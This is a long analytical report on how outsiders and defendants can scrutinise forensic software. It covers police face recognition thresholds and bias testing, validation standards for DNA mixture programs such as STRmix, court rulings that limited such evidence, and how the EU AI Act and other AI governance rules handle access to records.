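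UK police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some of these searches may have used systems other than the national database, so the 74% is not directly comparable with the earlier 56%. But it is so far above 14% that police almost certainly did not use the stricter setting for most searches.

The Home Office had planned to test the Idemia algorithm in operation early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias", but NPL found significant differences at some thresholds. If police lower the threshold to get more leads, as they did with Cognitec, false positives and differences between groups could return.

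In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government said it would legislate for police face recognition and create an independent body with power to enforce standards. This body is still only planned, but it could require forces to publish their thresholds.

### Why test results may not carry over to police searches

NPL's gallery was about a hundredth the size of the national database, and a larger gallery contains more strangers who could score highly. If comparisons were independent and the mix of faces stayed the same, a false positive rate of 2.7% in NPL's gallery would rise to about 94% in a gallery of 19 million. That is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' finding that about a quarter of searches returned nobody. The police gallery has a different mix of people, and poor images may lower strangers' scores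 as well as the right person's, so the real rate cannot be calculated from NPL's table alone.

Poor image quality is a problem in the gallery as well as in the probe. According to Biometric Update, a joint review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of police images collected from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. The reviewers wanted sharper custody photographs before Police Scotland joins the Home Office's new matching service. NPL warns that scores can change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold.

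NIST's programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, covers many more algorithms and uses larger galleries. It reports how often an algorithm fails to rank the right person first, which matters for investigation. It also reports how often the algorithm misses that person at a threshold set to limit false positives. Most of its images are mugshots and pictures from visa applications and border crossings.

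NIST also breaks down errors by sex, age and region of birth. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The categories are NIST's, so the figures almost certainly come from its tests. The comparison is probably between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and it omits the rates themselves. If the men's rate were 1 in 10 million, the women's would still be only about 1 in 28,000.

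Those results show that a high overall ranking does not guarantee similar error rates for everyone. They do not give the error rate of a particular police search, because NIST does not test the software version and threshold each force uses, the pictures it edits, or the officer who chooses from the candidate list.

### What a defendant still needs

NPL's two tests are good evidence that outsiders can audit a closed face recognition system. The tests revealed a bias serious enough for police chiefs to change a national setting, and they helped the Home Office assess a replacement. Anyone can also use the published table to put a rough limit on a threshold that officials refused to disclose. Reading the code would have been a poor substitute for testing, since code does not show how the trained network responds to real faces.

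National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reports on the Metropolitan Police's collection of test images also make it easier to compare products. In March 2026, NPL (2026) used the same approach for Apollo 4, live recognition software from another company, Corsight. Some police forces now explain the basic trade-off to the public. Essex Police (2026) says that a higher threshold reduces false positives but finds fewer of the people police are looking for, and that changing the threshold can alter the disparity between groups.

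A defendant can use such a test only if he knows which version police ran, what threshold they set and what score the software gave. The ruling in *Miles* entitles him to the version and the scale of the scores, along with the original picture and any edited copies. Suppose police ran Cognitec v5.5 with a threshold of 0.80. If the match scored 0.82, his lawyer could use NPL's figures to argue that it was weak evidence even with good photographs. If it scored 0.93, the same figures would help the prosecution, though an expert would still have to ask whether the probe image was as clear as NPL's.

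If police did not keep the score, they could try repeating the search with the same picture and software version. The gallery will probably have changed, so the candidate list may differ. But the software should give the same score to the same two photographs, provided police kept both and can still run the old version.

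## Do validation standards produce adequate audits?

The National Physical Laboratory, an outside body, tests face recognition software used by police forces, but American crime laboratories mostly test DNA software themselves. Before using STRmix or TrueAllele on evidence, a laboratory must complete an internal validation, in which it tries the program on samples whose contributors it knows. The results should establish the program's operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which it has performed acceptably. A laboratory might accept mixtures of up to four people and reject larger ones.

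A judge who cannot assess such a study may ask whether it met a recognised standard. In his *Memorandum Opinion* in *Anderson*, Brann treated TrueAllele's compliance with two sets of standards as a reason to admit its results. Cybergenetics later published *TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), a nine-page document on one of those sets.

### What each standard asks

The two sets of standards in *Anderson* came from SWGDAM, an FBI-supported group of laboratory scientists, and from the standards board (ASB) of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). Other standards apply to forensic laboratories more generally.

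| Standard | What it asks about software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| SWGDAM guidelines (2015) | Recommended tests, with numbers of contributors that fit the laboratory's intended use | No one enforces them, though courts refer to them |
| FBI Quality Assurance Standards | Validation before use on cases | Outside auditors, for laboratories in the national DNA database |
| ASB Standard 018 (2020) | Tests of accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision on mixtures like those in casework | No one, unless a laboratory adopts it or a court asks |
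| ISO/IEC 17025 | Validation as extensive as the use requires, in testing laboratories of every kind | Accreditation bodies |
| ISO 21043 | Rules for the forensic process, including interpretation and reporting, with no specific tests for DNA software | No regulator of its own |
| Forensic Science Regulator's code (England and Wales) | A validation plan with acceptance criteria, and a report that compares the results with them | The national accreditation body and the Regulator |

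Accreditation is a common check, but assessors mainly look at whether a laboratory has validated its methods and follows them, and they do not normally repeat the validation tests. A note in ISO/IEC 17025's section on data systems also lets laboratories treat commercial software in general use as sufficiently validated for the range of uses it was designed for. That makes sense for a spreadsheet, but a DNA program's results depend on each laboratory's equipment and settings.

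The code for England and Wales has the most legal force. It took effect in October 2023 under an Act of Parliament, and courts may take a breach into account. Unlike ASB 018, it also requires a laboratory to define acceptable performance before testing begins.

ASB 018 is the most detailed American standard for this software, but it is voluntary. Many laboratories had validated their programs before it existed. AAFS's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2018) records a commenter's complaint that a draft "still doesn't make the standard retroactive". AAFS's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020) only advises laboratories to review their earlier validations and add to them where necessary.

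Texas's Department of Public Safety adopted the standard in October 2023. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that the department took until May 2025 to meet one provision in the annex's documentation section. OSAC, the NIST-run body that keeps a register of recommended forensic standards, announced in December 2025 that work would begin on a revision (OSAC, 2025). No second edition appears to have come out yet.

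### Five reports under a lenient reading

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared ASB 018 with five validation reports on STRmix, which total more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, for versions 2.4 and 2.7. The others came from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida, and the Maryland State Police.

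The researchers listed every action that ASB 018 requires of a laboratory's internal validation with the word "shall", then looked in each report for anything that could satisfy it. Where the wording was unclear, they chose the most lenient reading. For example, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of the variability in DNA testing, and they accepted any test of at least two samples that captured one source of variability. The standard also bars a laboratory from testing beyond the conditions covered in the developmental validation, but it defines developmental validation so broadly that the laboratory's own study could count as part of it, which makes the rule impossible to break.

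On this reading, all five reports complied. Three of them were older than the standard, and only Maryland's claimed to follow it. Laboratories could therefore satisfy this reading of ASB 018 without changing what they already did. The Texas department evidently read at least one provision more strictly.

The researchers then worked out what the drafters seemed to want at five stages of an audit and compared this with the reports.

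| Stage | Apparent aim | What the wording allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Testing the software with inputs that no analyst estimated |
| Standards identification | Define acceptable performance in advance | "Addressing" errors without a pass mark |
| Performance analysis | Test many kinds of sample, repeatedly | Testing a few samples without justifying the number |
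| Post-audit judgment | Restrict use where performance is poor | Reporting errors without restricting use |
| Audit communication | Let outsiders check the work | Leaving out details of the samples and results |

The aims are partly guesswork, because ASB 018 does not state them in one place. The researchers took some from an accompanying summary, including the aim that validation should identify the DNA profiles on which a program works. AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* warns that such summaries are not meant to interpret any part of a standard. Still, the aims are sensible, and an audit that missed them would be weak whatever the drafters intended.

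### Where the reports fall short

In real cases, analysts have to estimate the number of contributors to a mixture. In their tests, Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number, while New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates. In New York's tests of version 2.7, analysts set the number too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several true contributors to such mixtures got ratios that wrongly pointed towards exclusion. Testing with the true number leaves out this error, which can still occur in casework.

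According to New York's report, a trained analyst would notice and correct some of the program's wrong results. That may be true, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts notice them.

It is unclear who did the work described in Colorado's report. The report opens with a memo from the laboratory's quality director stating that ESR, which sells STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files. ESR's copyright notice also appears on New York's report for version 2.4. A developer's help is useful to a small laboratory, and the laboratory may have prepared and run the samples itself. But if ESR's staff chose the inputs, the results show how well they use the program. ASB 018 states that "the laboratory shall validate" the software but does not specify which parts of the work the laboratory must do itself.

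Mixtures of relatives' DNA are another weak point, because relatives share more alleles than unrelated people do. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures to test this. The other three reports mention only varying amounts of allele sharing, which would be true of almost any set of mixtures.

None of the reports clearly defined acceptable performance in advance. STRmix's false positive rate reached 1.3% in some of Maryland's tests, and its false negative rate reached 16%. Maryland's report concluded that the software had performed "as expected", without making clear what rates would have been unexpected. All five reports say that true contributors should get "high" ratios, but none specifies how high.

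The number of samples varied widely. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for false inclusions and exclusions, and New York tested 40 for version 2.7. If a fault affected whole mixtures at random, 17 clean results would still be compatible with a fault in about one in six mixtures. To see how much the ratio changes when an analyst repeats a run, Maryland used a single four-person mixture, while New York used eight mixtures of two to five people. Palm Beach did not measure this separately for version 2.6.2, relying partly on its earlier validation of version 2.4. All five laboratories checked the accuracy of the calculations only on DNA from one person, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable for this check under ASB 018.

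Jin and colleagues object that laboratories presented errors as correct behaviour. New York's first report, for example, describes false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The criticism is only partly fair, because even a program that calculates perfectly will give some strangers a high ratio. But the laboratories could have based a pass mark on the mathematical limit on how often that should happen. A sound program should give a ratio of 1,000 or more in at most about 100 of 100,000 comparisons with unrelated strangers, and a laboratory could treat a clearly higher count as a failure.

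Vague labels can also hide software faults. New York's report on version 2.7 describes some runs as "non-intuitive" because they failed or gave a ratio of zero. A STRmix fault that affected very long runs in versions up to 2.7.0 could have caused such results, but so could a wrong number of contributors. Readers cannot tell from the label which it was.

None of the five laboratories used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample. New York decided to report ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive, which keeps weak false positives out of court but not strong ones. Colorado's report advises analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that produced false negatives.

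Outsiders would struggle to check these results. The reports often describe the mixtures as "varying" in their proportions or amount of DNA without giving the range. New York's first report plots the ratios for non-contributors, including several false positives, on a graph but does not list the values.

NIST now sells laboratories and outside testers a kit that partly remedies this problem. According to Criminal Legal News' *A Critical Safeguard for the Accused*, the kit contains eight vials of DNA, two of them degraded, and a data sheet giving the contributors' exact profiles. Each vial holds about 900 nanograms, and a standard test needs at most one nanogram. But its mixtures contain DNA from no more than three people, so the kit cannot test a program on the four- and five-person mixtures that cause the most trouble.

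The study's five reports from four laboratories cannot represent the roughly 90 American laboratories that use STRmix, and they provide no evidence about TrueAllele. The reports came from a voluntary repository, whose contributors may be more careful than other laboratories, or at least more open. The researchers only read reports, so they could have missed tests that a laboratory ran but did not describe. An accreditation assessor might also reject some of what the researchers accepted. Two of the paper's five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this software, and the paper acknowledges that their experience shaped which practices it examined. However, anyone can check the main findings against the published reports.

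### The case for flexible rules

Laboratories have good reasons to want flexible rules. They use different test kits and instruments, and a laboratory that sees mostly two-person mixtures would gain little from months of work on five-person ones. Testing can also take years, as it did at New Jersey's state police laboratory. A fixed number of samples would be somewhat arbitrary, and laboratories might stop once they reached it, even if their results gave them reason to test more.

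Standard-setters also have to get people to agree. Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard* describes a consensus process that included the views of forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers. Such a group can accept words such as "address" and "consider" more easily than a numerical limit.

Jin and colleagues accept that laboratories need some discretion. They would have each laboratory write down the samples it intends to analyse and the performance it would accept, without requiring every laboratory to test five-person mixtures or use the same pass mark. They also want the standard to specify who must do each part of the work. A laboratory with simple cases could then set itself a narrow range. Writing down the range seems a small demand in return for this flexibility, since a laboratory that cannot state its range can hardly tell whether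 a sample falls outside it.

They also want people outside the laboratories, especially defence lawyers, to help design standards. Lawyers could already take part in the process that produced ASB 018, so being allowed to comment may not be enough.

### When a laboratory's limits kept evidence out

Validation can restrict the use of software when a laboratory sets a clear limit and a judge enforces it. In January 2020, San Diego police found a handgun in a car in which Francisco Ortiz was a passenger. Adam Dutra, an analyst at the police laboratory, estimated that five people had left DNA on it, and STRmix gave a ratio of 542 million in favour of Ortiz being one of them. The laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors and treated larger mixtures as unsuitable. Krane, testifying for Ortiz, said there were at least six contributors.

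At several loci the profile showed twelve peaks, which would mean at least six people if all the peaks were real. Dutra thought two were measurement artefacts. But nobody had told him that a mother and daughter had also been in the car. A parent and child share at least one allele at every locus, and a shared allele shows up as one peak, so if both had left DNA on the gun, one of the ten remaining peaks could have been two overlapping ones. The sample was also small, and repeated testing had used some of it up.

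Judge Gonzalo Curiel excluded the result in June 2024 (FindLaw, *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*). He held that prosecutors had not shown that the mixture was of a kind for which the laboratory had validated STRmix. A similar 2019 ruling, *United States v. Williams*, excluded results from a program called Bullet, which the laboratory had validated for four contributors but not five.

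Curiel relied partly on a 2018 study of 31 laboratories by STRmix's developers. Analysts had set the number of contributors too low for 64% of five-person mixtures and for every six-person mixture. He thought such studies suggested "overwhelmingly" that Dutra had undercounted contributors too.

The studies alone do not show that. The relevant figure is the share of mixtures called five-person that really have six contributors, which depends on how common five- and six-person mixtures are. Suppose they are equally common, and analysts call every six-person mixture and 36% of five-person mixtures five-person. About 74% of the mixtures they call five-person would have six contributors. If five-person mixtures were three times as common as six-person ones, the share would be 48%. Both figures are upper limits, because analysts would call some six-person mixtures four-person. The twelve peaks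 and the two relatives were better evidence of a sixth contributor in this case.

Prosecutors also argued that a wrong number of contributors would not matter, because undercounting usually makes STRmix less likely to implicate someone. They had some evidence from the San Diego laboratory's own tests. When the laboratory undercounted five-person mixtures, some non-contributors got ratios above 1, but the highest was 539, about a million times lower than Ortiz's. Curiel replied that none of the studies had tested the effect of a wrong number on six-person mixtures. He added that if the number made no difference, the laboratory could have run six-person mixtures as five-person ones, which its manual did not allow.

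The laboratory's limit reflected its computing capacity more than its error rates. Its computers had once been unable to handle mixtures of five or more people, and most laboratories still could not run mixtures of six. In the laboratory's 2016 validation, an analyst got the number of contributors wrong for 45% of the five-person mixtures, yet the laboratory later accepted such mixtures. The limit still helped Ortiz because it was definite enough for a judge to apply. Curiel would have had much less to enforce if the report had only advised caution.

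In *United States v. Lewis*, decided in Minnesota in 2020, the judge found that published studies supported the use of STRmix on mixtures of up to four people. According to Jin and colleagues, the court admitted some of the DNA evidence and excluded some after considering the laboratory's tested range. Prosecutors in *Ortiz* pointed out that the laboratory in *Lewis* had got the number of contributors wrong in 55% to 65% of its tests and could not process five-person mixtures. But Curiel distinguished *Lewis* because its four-person sample showed few particular signs of a fifth contributor.

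The limit in *United States v. Johnston* concerned the question the analyst used the software to answer. Prosecutors accused Tyler Johnston of sexually abusing a child, and the US Army's crime laboratory tested stains on a bedspread from the family home. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, 2025), filed for Johnston's side, STRmix calculated that the DNA was at least a quintillion times more probable if it came from Johnston, his wife and the child than if it came from his wife and two unknown, unrelated people.

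That comparison made little sense for a bedspread used by a family of six. If the DNA did not come from one member of the family, it probably came from another, and relatives' DNA can produce high ratios when the program compares them only with strangers. The laboratory had asked for samples from all the children, but investigators never supplied them. STRmix has a feature for considering unknown relatives, but the laboratory could not use it because, despite a decade of experience with the program, it had not validated that feature. The laboratory was the first in America to use STRmix on cases, in November 2014, according to a prosecution brief from *Caneiro* published by New Jersey Courts (2025).

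*United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, summarises the ruling of 30 March 2025, in which the judge excluded the DNA results as unreliable because of gaps in the laboratory's capabilities and in the information the government had given it. She also excluded them as irrelevant, since nobody disputed that the family's DNA was on its own bedspread, and as unfairly prejudicial. The problem was broader than samples outside a laboratory's tested range, which is how Jin and colleagues describe the case. Validating the feature for relatives would have allowed a fairer comparison, but it could not have shown when or how anyone's DNA reached the bedspread.

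The government appealed to the Second Circuit, where the defence groups filed their brief on 1 December 2025. The court does not appear to have published a decision.

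## Do AI assurance rules open these systems to scrutiny?

A laboratory can satisfy a forensic standard such as ASB 018 and still tell outsiders very little. Governments and standards bodies have written general rules for artificial intelligence that call for developers and users to document how a system works, how well it works and who supervises it. These rules could help a defendant even if they gave him no right to read the documents, because a court can order disclosure only of records that someone kept. In *Miles*, the state police had no record of any face search in the case.

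### Does the EU AI Act cover forensic software?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed in its Annex III. Some duties apply to any developer that sells such a system in the EU, wherever it is based, and others apply to the police force or laboratory that uses it. The Act does not bind police in Britain or the United States, though Florida's FACES system uses algorithms from Idemia, a French company.

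Face search is on the list as "remote biometric identification". AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the original text in a database of AI laws, defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Comparing a robber's face from a shop's video with a mugshot gallery fits this definition. The definition of biometric data also mentions fingerprints, so automated searches of prints from crime scenes probably count too. The version of the list in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

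The Act lets a developer exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), requiring a human to check the results would not be enough to qualify. A preparatory component must be genuinely separable from the rest, and must not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" how officials examine an individual case. A candidate list influences whom police investigate, so it would be hard to defend as preparation, though police might object that it is only a lead and that an officer makes the decision, and the trial judge in *Arteaga* had reasoned the other way.

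However, the developer makes this assessment itself, though it must write down its reasons and show them to a regulator on request. Jin and colleagues cite research on a similar weakness in a New York City law on hiring software, which gives companies wide discretion to decide whether their tools need an audit.

It is less clear whether the Act covers DNA mixture software. The Act covers only software that "infers" how to generate its outputs and has some autonomy. STRmix and TrueAllele infer genotype weights by simulation, but people wrote the statistical models, and the programs do not learn from examples as a neural network does. The Commission's 2021 proposal named "Bayesian estimation", the family of methods these programs use, among the techniques it would cover, but the final Act has no such list.

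Even if the programs count as AI, Annex III has no entry for DNA. The nearest one covers AI that helps law enforcement "evaluate the reliability of evidence". A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence, which is not quite the same as its reliability. A court might still read the entry broadly, since it would be odd to regulate software that assesses evidence but leave out software for DNA, the evidence juries find most persuasive. The biometrics entry fits less well, because laboratories usually compare a mixture with a named suspect and EU data protection law defines genetic data separately from biometric data. If the evidence entry applies, it would also cover private laboratories working for the police, as Bode did in *Caneiro*.

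The Commission's guidelines will not settle these questions, because they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the introduction to the guidelines. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of the year.

### When the duties begin

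Most of the Act's duties for forensic software do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national regulators were not ready in time.

Systems already on the market by then have longer to comply. Those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless the developer significantly changes the design, which brings the duties forward. New copies of an old model get the same grace period. A police force could therefore buy a face search program in 2028 and use it for two years without the required documentation, if the developer had first sold that model in time and had not redesigned it. This gives developers a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even if a redesign would reduce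 errors.

Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built its gallery. It has also banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abducted children. The rule that regulators must keep developers' secrets has applied since 2 August 2025, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That is 28 months before developers have to write most of the documents it will protect.

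### What developers and police must write down

From December 2027, the developer of a high-risk system must keep a technical file. The file must describe the system's logic and main design choices, the data used to train and test it, and the version and how it relates to earlier ones. It must also include dated and signed test reports and the system's accuracy for the groups of people on whom police will use it. The developer must keep the file for ten years. For a face search, such a file would contain the answers to most of the technical questions Arteaga's lawyer asked.

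Who checks the file depends on the system. A company selling face search software to police can certify its own product if it follows official European standards in full. Otherwise the regulator must assess the product before sale, and can examine the trained network if other methods are not enough. DNA software in the "reliability of evidence" category would need only the developer's own certificate. Jin and colleagues use "audit washing" to describe audits that make inadequate systems look credible, and self-certification against a vague standard would carry that risk.

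Police receive less than the full file, but the developer must give them instructions that state the system's accuracy, describe conditions that affect it, and enable them to interpret its output. An officer who gets a "93% match", as in Robert Dillon's case, should then be able to look up what the figure means. The instructions may also describe the test data, but the developer does not have to give police the data or the code.

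The software must also keep logs. For a face search, Article 12 of the Act requires these to record at least the times of use, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the names of the people who checked the result. This minimum does not include the score, the threshold, the software version or the rest of the candidate list. A regulator could argue that the Act's general traceability duty requires more, but if a developer logs only the minimum, a defence lawyer may be unable to judge how strong a match was.

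Police must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Francisco Arteaga waited nearly four years in jail for a trial, so a defendant in his position would depend on someone having copied the logs into the case file in time. The Act helps by requiring police to record each face search in the relevant police file, but it does not specify how detailed the record must be.

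The Act also requires at least two trained people to separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law treats this as disproportionate for police. Two people can catch a careless error, but a convincing lookalike may fool both of them. The Act also forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a search result. Officers in Dillon's case also had a witness's choice from a photo array, so this ban might not have prevented his arrest.

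Police who search for a particular suspect in recorded images need approval from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours. They need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. The searches in *Arteaga* and *Tolbert* seem to have been initial identifications. The exemption is practical, since police can hardly name the person they hope to identify, but it leaves many of the searches that produce a suspect without review by anyone outside the police.

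### Who may read the records

For police systems, the regulator will be a country's data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74* entitles the regulator to "full access" to the developer's documentation and the training, validation and test data. A regulator investigating false matches among Black women could test the system on the developer's data and then on new faces, rather than rely on the developer's summary.

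Regulators can also see the source code if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements. But they must first exhaust tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or find them insufficient. Testing first makes sense for face recognition, where tests reveal more than code does. It could work badly for a program like New York's FST, whose hidden function left the number of false inclusions unchanged. A regulator who ran only the usual tests might be satisfied and never ask for the code.

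Regulators can enforce these duties with fines. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches. Each country decides whether its public bodies, including the police, can be fined, so regulators have more certain leverage over a software company than over the police force that chose the threshold.

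Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the same records. Under the 2026 amendments, they must send their requests to the AI regulator, which must give them what they need and get it from the developer or the police if necessary. These authorities keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

A regulator will usually keep what it learns confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the rule that authorities must protect trade secrets, "including source code". If a police force develops its own system, the technical file must stay on police premises, where the regulator's security-cleared staff can read it. But the confidentiality rule does not override duties to provide information under national criminal law, so a judge with the power to order disclosure in a criminal case can still use that power.

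The public learns even less, because the Act's public register of high-risk systems keeps police systems in a closed section that only the Commission and the relevant national regulators can read. Their entries omit even the short description of inputs and operating logic that other entries contain. There is a reasonable case for hiding how police watch a particular suspect, but it is hard to see how a criminal could exploit knowing that a force uses a particular company's software to search mugshots.

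Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, contains the right most useful to a defendant. People seriously affected by a decision based on an AI system's output can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Someone wrongly arrested after a face search might learn that his name came from software, which defendants in many American cases were never told.

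But the right applies only to a decision taken "on the basis of" the system's output. Police who arrest someone after a witness picks him from a photo array could argue that they relied on the witness. National laws can also create exceptions, and an account of the software's role need not include its score scale or error rates. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, also argues that the right may have limited effect in practice. The right has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start only in December 2027.

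A defendant must also know that AI was used before they can ask about it. Police have to tell people about the use of high-risk AI only as far as data protection law for law enforcement requires, and that law lets countries delay or withhold notice to protect an investigation. The law firm Steptoe explains that anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the regulator. A complaint may lead to an inspection, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to the documents the inspectors read.

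The Act's help to defendants may therefore be mostly indirect. A 2012 EU directive gives accused people access to the material evidence that the authorities hold. Once police have to record each search in the case file, a lawyer can use that right to ask for the record. The technical file is harder to obtain because the developer holds it.

### Voluntary frameworks and government rules

American developers and police have no comparable statute. The best-known American guide is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It asks organisations to assign responsibility for an AI system, work out whom it could harm, measure how it performs and act on what they find. It also asks them to document their test sets and metrics, record the conditions under which the results hold, and involve assessors who did not build the system. A police force that did all this for a face search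 would have most of the information a defendant needs. But the framework is voluntary, nobody inspects those who say they follow it, and it gives outsiders no right to see the documents.

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, an organisation must show an outside auditor that it has policies, risk assessments and controls for managing its AI systems, including assessments of their effects on people. The auditor certifies the organisation's management, not the accuracy of a product. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate while its program gave misleading likelihood ratios, much as an accredited crime laboratory can use a poorly validated method. Customers usually see the certificate but not the evidence the company showed the auditor.

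In April 2025 the White House budget office issued binding instructions to US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Identifying criminal suspects is presumed to be a high-impact use. Agencies had until April 2026 to put safeguards in place, including tests before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight, and they must stop using any system that does not comply. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data has to test the system by other means, such as sending it queries and studying the answers. This approach is in effect consistent with Perlin's view that secrecy is no obstacle to testing, but it makes the agency using the system responsible for the tests.

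The memorandum leaves several gaps. An agency can decide that a particular use is not high-impact after all, and one that treats face matches only as leads might argue that they are not the "principal basis" for any decision. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard. Agencies must publish lists of their AI systems, with exceptions for sensitive uses, but need not publish the full test results. The memorandum binds the FBI but not the city and state police involved in most of the face recognition cases described so far. It also gives defendants no right they can enforce in court.

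In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard comes closest to informing the public directly. Government policy, rather than statute, requires central government departments to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people, describing its purpose, data, performance, risks and human oversight. Police forces may publish records but do not have to. The standard covers the Home Office, which provides the national database that police search for faces, but departments can withhold information that would harm law enforcement. Even with the standard in place, the Home Office refused to tell journalists what threshold police were using on that database.

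### Two stalled American proposals

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a narrower rule for AI in court, draft Rule 707, for public comment. The rule would have applied when a lawyer offered a machine's output without an expert witness to explain it. The judge would have had to apply the same reliability test to the output as to an expert's opinion, unless it came from a simple scientific instrument.

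That proposal, Rule 707, has stalled, so federal courts have no such rule to use. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that a federal proposal to apply the expert rules to "machine-generated" evidence "did not survive" public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* is slightly less final, describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. Critics worried about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

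Rule 707 would probably have changed little for the software described here. DNA results normally reach a jury through an expert, so *Daubert* already applies to them in federal court, and prosecutors seldom offer the results of face searches at all. Bellin points out, however, that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. A similar problem would arise if an officer told a jury that face recognition software had "identified" someone. Rule 707 would have made the judge examine the software's reliability first, but it would not have given the defence a new right to the threshold or the code.

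The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have gone much further. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but Congress has not passed it. Forensic's *Bill Questions Proprietary Algorithms Used in Probabilistic Genotyping Software* explains the first version. The bill would have stopped developers from using trade secrecy to keep their source code from defendants. NIST would have set standards for forensic software and tested programs against them, and federal agencies and crime laboratories could have used only software that passed. Defendants would also have been entitled to a working copy of the version used in their case. The bill combined the access that the defence wanted with the examination before use that engineers wanted.

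The bill provided for testing the software as well as reviewing its code. Perlin still made his usual case against code review, telling the magazine that people find out about a car by driving it, not by studying the plans.

He repeated his warning about innovation and made a stronger objection, that removing liability for misuse of secret material would "encourage bad acts that could bankrupt innovators". An expert who leaked the code to a competitor could do real damage. A fair law would keep penalties for that, but it could still deny developers the right to refuse disclosure.

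STRmix's representatives objected on different grounds, calling the SWGDAM guidelines robust and saying it would be "challenging to develop and administer standards that improve on them". Nobody enforces those guidelines, so an enforced standard would improve on them in at least one respect. The difficulty of administering such a programme is a more serious objection. NIST is not a regulator, so Congress would have had to give it money and staff as well as an instruction.

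### Access for regulators and access for the accused

The table shows what access the rules adopted so far provide. Articles cited are from the EU AI Act, which will apply to new face search systems from December 2027 and to DNA software only if it counts as high-risk. *Miles* and *Pickett* are court rulings that apply in New Jersey. They are included because the defendant's column would otherwise be almost empty. "No rule" means nobody has to grant access, though developers and testers sometimes publish the information.

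| Information | Police or laboratory | Regulator | Defendant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score scale | Article 13, through the instructions for use | Article 74 | No AI rule; *Miles* | No rule |
| Threshold | Article 13 for any advice needed to interpret results; police often set it themselves | Article 74 for the developer's settings; Article 26 for police records, if they include it | No AI rule; Article 86 might prompt police to mention it | No rule for police forces |
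| Error rates | Article 13; M-25-21 makes US federal agencies run tests | Article 74 | No AI rule; *Miles* | UK transparency standard, for central government tools |
| Version history | Article 13, for changes planned in advance | Article 74 | No AI rule; *Miles* for the version used, *Pickett* for fault reports | No rule |
| Test data | Article 13, for a description where appropriate | Article 74, in full | No AI rule; *Pickett* for test records | UK transparency standard, for a description |
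| Source code | No rule | Article 74, if tests and documents are not enough | No AI rule; *Pickett*, if the defendant shows a particular need | No rule |

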